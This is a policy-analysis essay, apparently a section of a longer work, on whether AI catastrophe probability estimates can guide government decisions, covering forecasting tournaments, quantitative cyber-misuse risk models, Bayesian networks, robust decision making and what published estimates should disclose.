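Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from about 0.1% to over 90%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base decisions on such numbers. Defenders of forecasting reply that any decision about AI relies on some estimate of the risk, even if nobody writes it down.

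### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, though they don't object to people forecasting extinction or to companies using the forecasts. A government that stops developers from releasing AI systems openly, for example, owes an explanation to everyone who would have benefited. An expert's estimate of a 10% risk is a weak explanation unless the expert can say how they arrived at it.

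Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no similar past cases for human extinction caused by AI. People have suggested comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics connects an asteroid's size to how often one hits and how much damage it does. There is no such theory for AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that extrapolating from deaths AI has already caused wouldn't work either. There are too few deaths to show a trend, and the result would describe today's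 AI systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

Estimates of the chance of AI-caused catastrophe therefore rest on judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

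Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare events are reliable, because it can hide bad judgement about them. Suppose one forecaster always gives an event's true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, each forecaster would need to make around a hundred million forecasts for there to be a 95% chance that the better one gets the better score.

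That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only when the true probability is below 1%, and about 100,000 questions are enough. If every question has a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Testing skill at forecasting rare events is therefore less hopeless than the essay suggests. But nobody has 1,000 questions that resemble AI extinction, so the lack of comparable cases is the main obstacle here too.

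Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge that there are also reasons to expect underestimates, but leave them out because they think the burden of proof should be on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable view about who has to justify a policy, but it isn't evidence about which way the estimates are wrong.

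### The number inside a decision

Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth. The government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe without the programme, the expected benefit is 0.1 × *p* × $100 trillion, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the programme because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, even if no official has estimated it.

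This reply is right but incomplete, because the decision alone doesn't show what the government thinks *p* is. The government might instead doubt that the programme would work, put a lower value on avoiding the catastrophe, or consider some restrictions illegitimate regardless of their costs and benefits.

The calculation makes the question easier, because the government only has to decide whether *p* is above 0.1%. Both medians from the tournament exceed 0.1%, so the AI experts and the superforecasters could agree on the programme while disagreeing about the risk by a factor of eight. If the programme cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 1%, and the two medians would be on opposite sides of it.

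Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader added that the recommended policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

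A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single probability of catastrophe doesn't show. If astronomers were certain that people would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they would put the chance of an impact near zero. A government that cancelled the deflection programme because of that estimate would make the estimate wrong. Carlsmith's 5% estimate similarly includes his guess about how well society will respond to early accidents, so it isn't an estimate of the risk if governments do nothing.

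### Engineering models of narrower harms

Since 2025, researchers have built AI risk models that look more like those used for reactors, partly because regulators have started asking for them. The European Union's code of practice for developers of the most advanced AI models requires "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method with six steps, developed at the non-profit SaferAI. Analysts

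1. choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method of attack;
2. split each scenario into quantities they can estimate;
3. estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI;
4. choose evidence of what AI systems can do, such as scores on standard tests;
5. ask experts how an AI system with a given score would change each quantity;
6. combine the answers using a Monte Carlo simulation.

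The expected yearly damage from cyberattacks is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × the chance of success × the damage per success. If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises all four quantities by 20%, the damage roughly doubles, to $207 million. The simulation gives a range of results, so an analyst can say, for example, that there is a 90% chance that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion.

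*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by powerful states. In each scenario, an attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds, such as getting into the network and then spreading through it (an AND structure). A stage has an OR structure if any one of several techniques is enough to complete it. The simulation drew all the answers from one expert at a time, which avoided mixing different people's answers, the practice that lowered Froolow's estimate.

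Nine cybersecurity experts answered the questions for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Asking people thousands of questions was impractical, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had a language model answer in the roles of five different experts. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Estimated damage was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI in seven scenarios and lower in two. The two decreases arose partly because the original ranges had long upper tails, which raised their averages, and the language model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. An average could therefore fall even if the best guess hardly changed.

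In the ransomware scenario, the researchers compared the language model's estimates with those of human experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's. The results for the other eight scenarios rely on the language model's estimates, which nobody has compared with those of human experts.

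Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the estimates only to compare risks or see whether they are rising or falling. The models leave out entirely new kinds of attack and how defenders would respond to AI.

### Networks and thresholds

AI companies' safety policies usually set thresholds for what a system can do, such as giving "meaningful uplift" to someone planning a cyberattack. People can interpret "meaningful" differently. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to turn such thresholds into probabilities. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones influence others. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities that directly influence it.

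A tiny network might have one arrow, from "this AI system can run a phishing campaign" to "phishing losses become intolerable". Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system can run a campaign. The chance of intolerable losses is 30% if it can and 5% if it can't, so overall it is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, or 10%. If the system then passes a test that 90% of capable systems and 10% of incapable ones pass, the chance that it can run a campaign rises to 69% and the chance of intolerable losses to 22%.

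A full network would combine test results, reports of real attacks and experts' judgements into a probability for each level of risk, such as "low" or "intolerable". Analysts could work backwards from an intolerable outcome to its likely causes, or change one input to see which threshold it affects. Unlike the simplest fault trees, a network can show one cause, such as the maintenance crew that worked on both pumps, affecting several later steps.

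Standard networks can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. They can also require 1,024 probabilities for an event with ten yes-or-no causes, one for each combination of causes. Jackson and colleagues point out that a network doesn't need a history of catastrophes, but without that history, most of the important numbers will come from expert judgement. Society still has to decide how much risk is intolerable.

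These models cover much narrower harms than extinction. California's law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Fifty people are about one in every 160 million alive today, so a good model of that risk could be almost no help in estimating the chance that everyone dies. Murray and colleagues also intend their method to cover loss of control over AI, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks, where there are at least records of past losses.

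### A workshop on what is missing

In September 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues, who had worked on both approaches, published *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, based on a workshop with 22 experts. They found that the structure of these models was still an open question, even for cyberattacks.

Most current models treat their parameters as independent, which the paper says is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Five parameters have 10 possible links between pairs, and 10 parameters have 45. Estimating every link would add many uncertain numbers, which the paper gives as a reason to build models with fewer parameters.

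Most models also describe one kind of attack against fixed defences, although attackers and defenders adapt within hours during an attack and from month to month afterwards. Analysts could build this adaptation into their models or replace the models often. Workshop participants worried that the field didn't have enough money or people to keep up.

The paper suggests that many current totals may be closer to lower bounds, because a model that covers only some scenarios leaves out the harm from the rest. That makes the totals less useful to a regulator who wants assurance that a system is safe. But a total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high. In the ransomware scenario, the estimates from the human experts and the language model differed by more than a factor of ten, so a total could be too high even with many scenarios missing.

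There are no past catastrophes to check the models against, so the workshop's partial remedies were to test individual components against data and to run sensitivity tests. Participants also suggested checking whether the most important inputs stay the same when different experts supply the numbers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't guarantee that a model represents the real world accurately.

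The workshop moved towards agreeing that the field needs several models, not just one. A model for deciding whether a system has crossed a threshold may need cautious assumptions, while a model for choosing between safety measures must accurately represent what causes the harm. The paper also recommends comparing or averaging models with different structures.

### When models agree on what to do first

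Two models may give different estimates of a risk but the same result for which measure would reduce it most. Jackson and colleagues argue that this agreement may matter more for decisions than an accurate estimate of the total risk.

For example, suppose an attacker has to trick an employee and then spread through the company's network. One model gives each step a 10% chance of success, so the whole attack has a 1% chance. Another gives the steps 60% and 50% chances, so the attack has a 30% chance. Staff training would halve the chance of tricking an employee, and dividing up the network would cut the chance of spreading by a fifth. Training reduces the risk more in both models, although their estimates of that risk differ by a factor of 30.

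This agreement comes from the AND structure, in which halving the probability of any required step halves the total, whatever the other probabilities are. It is therefore not two independent pieces of evidence for training.

Suppose an attack can succeed through either tricking an employee, which has a 10% chance of working, or exploiting a software flaw, which has a 2% chance. The total chance of success is 11.8%. Halving the first probability cuts the total to 6.9%, while halving the second cuts it only to 10.9%, so reducing the first matters more. In a model with the two probabilities swapped, the ranking would be reversed. Agreement on a ranking is therefore better evidence when the models have different structures and could easily have disagreed.

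A ranking of measures also doesn't show whether the best one is worth its cost. If training costs $1 billion and halves the expected damage, it saves $25 billion in a model where that damage is $50 billion, but only $500 million in a model where it is $1 billion.

### Choosing how much uncertainty to report

In 1996, the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell described six levels, numbered 0 to 5, at which an analyst can treat uncertainty. The last column gives a typical example of when each level is enough.

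| Level | What the analyst reports | When this may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whether the harm could happen at all | Removing the danger is cheap |
| 1 | The worst possible outcome | Even the worst outcome is tolerable |
| 2 | A plausible upper limit, without the most far-fetched cases | People can afford to prepare for that limit |
| 3 | A best estimate | Mistakes are small and tend to even out |
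| 4 | One set of probabilities for different amounts of harm, combining all the uncertainty | The decision depends on the average loss |
| 5 | Several sets of probabilities, based on different assumptions | The decision depends on which experts or models are right |

Level 1 is little help with AI, because the worst possible outcome is extinction under almost any policy. A single figure such as 10% is at level 3 or 4, depending on how much uncertainty the forecaster included. The table of pump failures under three structures was close to level 5. Policymakers usually need level 5 for a dispute like the one between Carlsmith and Soares, since a combined figure would hide why the two disagree.

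A government can sometimes decide using a range of probabilities, without choosing a single figure. For example, a $10 billion safety programme might be worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.1%. If every credible model puts the risk between 0.5% and 10%, the government should fund the programme. If the models range from 0.01% to 10%, the range alone doesn't settle the matter, because some estimates are below 0.1%.

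In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, the CSET brief that proposed Belief and Plausibility, Lohn (2026) suggests asking each expert for three numbers that add up to 100%: how certain they are of a catastrophe, how certain they are that there won't be one, and how much they don't know. An expert who answers 25%, 75% and 0% claims to know everything relevant, while one who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6% claims to know almost nothing. Lohn calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, so both answers give 25%. But the second expert has a Belief of only 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%.

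These estimates could help a policymaker see whether two experts disagree about the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it, or how much anyone knows. They don't always help with the decision. A range of 0.1% to 99.7%, for example, is too wide to help, because hardly any policy depends on whether the risk falls outside it.

Combining experts' estimates requires another choice of method. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, and assign the remaining 85% and 80% to there being no catastrophe. One standard rule gives a combined figure of 4.2%, while another gives a range from 3% to 32%. If those remaining percentages instead represent ignorance, both rules give a range from 32% to 100%. Lohn acknowledges this as an important shortcoming.

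### Testing policies instead of predicting

In robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed, analysts start with policies instead of a prediction. They test each policy in many models, keep the policies that do tolerably well in most models, and look for the conditions in which each one fails. They can then try to revise the policies to fix those weaknesses.

The table compares two policies under three structures, using invented numbers. A catastrophe costs 1,000 units. Compulsory safety testing costs 2 units, and a moratorium on the most advanced AI systems costs 60. Each total is the policy's cost plus 1,000 times the chance of catastrophe.

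| Structure | Risk with testing | Risk with a moratorium | Total for testing | Total for a moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs every one of several steps | 0.5% | 0.2% | **7** | 62 |
| Any of several routes is enough | 15% | 4% | 152 | **100** |
| A race, in which people must study advanced AI to make it safe | 6% | 9% | **62** | 150 |

Testing has a lower total than the moratorium in two of the three structures. In the third, its total is 52 units higher. The moratorium's total is up to 88 units higher than testing's, so someone who wants to avoid a large mistake would choose testing, and could do so without estimating how likely each structure is.

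The analyst can also calculate how probable the several-routes structure must be for the moratorium to have the lower expected total. If the two structures that favour testing are equally likely, that threshold is about 58%. Two officials may find it easier to discuss whether the probability is above the threshold than to agree on an exact figure.

A better policy might combine the two. Suppose the government prepares a moratorium, which adds 2 units to the total, and imposes it only if testing shows that several dangerous routes exist. If testing gives this warning 80% of the time, the total in the several-routes structure falls from 152 to about 114. If there are no false alarms, the totals in the other two structures rise by only 2 units. But this works only if the warning comes in time, which Carlsmith expects and Soares doubts. If it never comes, the total in the several-routes structure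 rises to 154.

As in a multiverse analysis, the result depends on which structures the analyst chooses. The analyst doesn't have to assign them probabilities, but still has to judge which ones belong in the table. Suppose an analyst adds a fourth structure, in which the risk is 30% with testing and 5% with a moratorium. The totals are then 302 units for testing and 110 for the moratorium. Testing is worse by 192 units, so someone who wants to avoid a large mistake should switch to the moratorium.

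The choice of policy also depends on the decision rule. With the original three structures, comparing only each policy's highest total would narrowly favor the moratorium, at 150 against 152. Narayanan and Kapoor's condition that a policy must do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible would rule out the moratorium, however badly testing did in the other structures. Their condition can reject a policy because of the most optimistic structure alone, just as a rule that a policy must work in the most dangerous structure could reject one because of that structure alone.

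Robust decision making is most convincing when a policy does well even after its opponents have added their own structures to the table.

### What an estimate should disclose

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind each estimate, not to stop publishing. They praise the 2022 tournament for recording participants' reasons in detail. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that only ask many researchers for a number and publish the average.

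Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%. Nobody could tell from the figure alone whether she meant extinction or something milder, or by what date. For a policymaker to be able to use an estimate, it should come with at least this information:

- The outcome, the deadline and any conditions, such as whether the estimate assumes that people build advanced AI or that governments take action.
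- The events in the model and how they combine, including which steps the analyst treated as independent.
- The routes to catastrophe and to safety that the analyst left out, and any allowance for them.
- Which numbers come from data and which from judgement.
- Who supplied the judgements, who refused to answer, and how the analyst averaged the answers.
- The results under rival structures, including any the analyst tried and rejected.
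- What evidence would change the estimate, and by how much.

Carlsmith's original report does well on most of these, but readers can't tell from his later update whether he had become more worried about alignment, society's response or something else.

Lohn suggests that policymakers who ask an expert for the probability of a catastrophe should then ask how strong the evidence for it is and how strong the evidence against it is.

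Publishing a risk model in full isn't always safe. A detailed model of how someone could use AI to make a biological weapon might help an attacker find the easiest route. Jackson and colleagues call for tiered disclosure, in which different readers get different amounts of detail. Regulators and independent reviewers could see the whole model, while the public sees the definitions, the main assumptions and the range of results. The public would then have to rely on the reviewers to check whether the hidden steps make sense.
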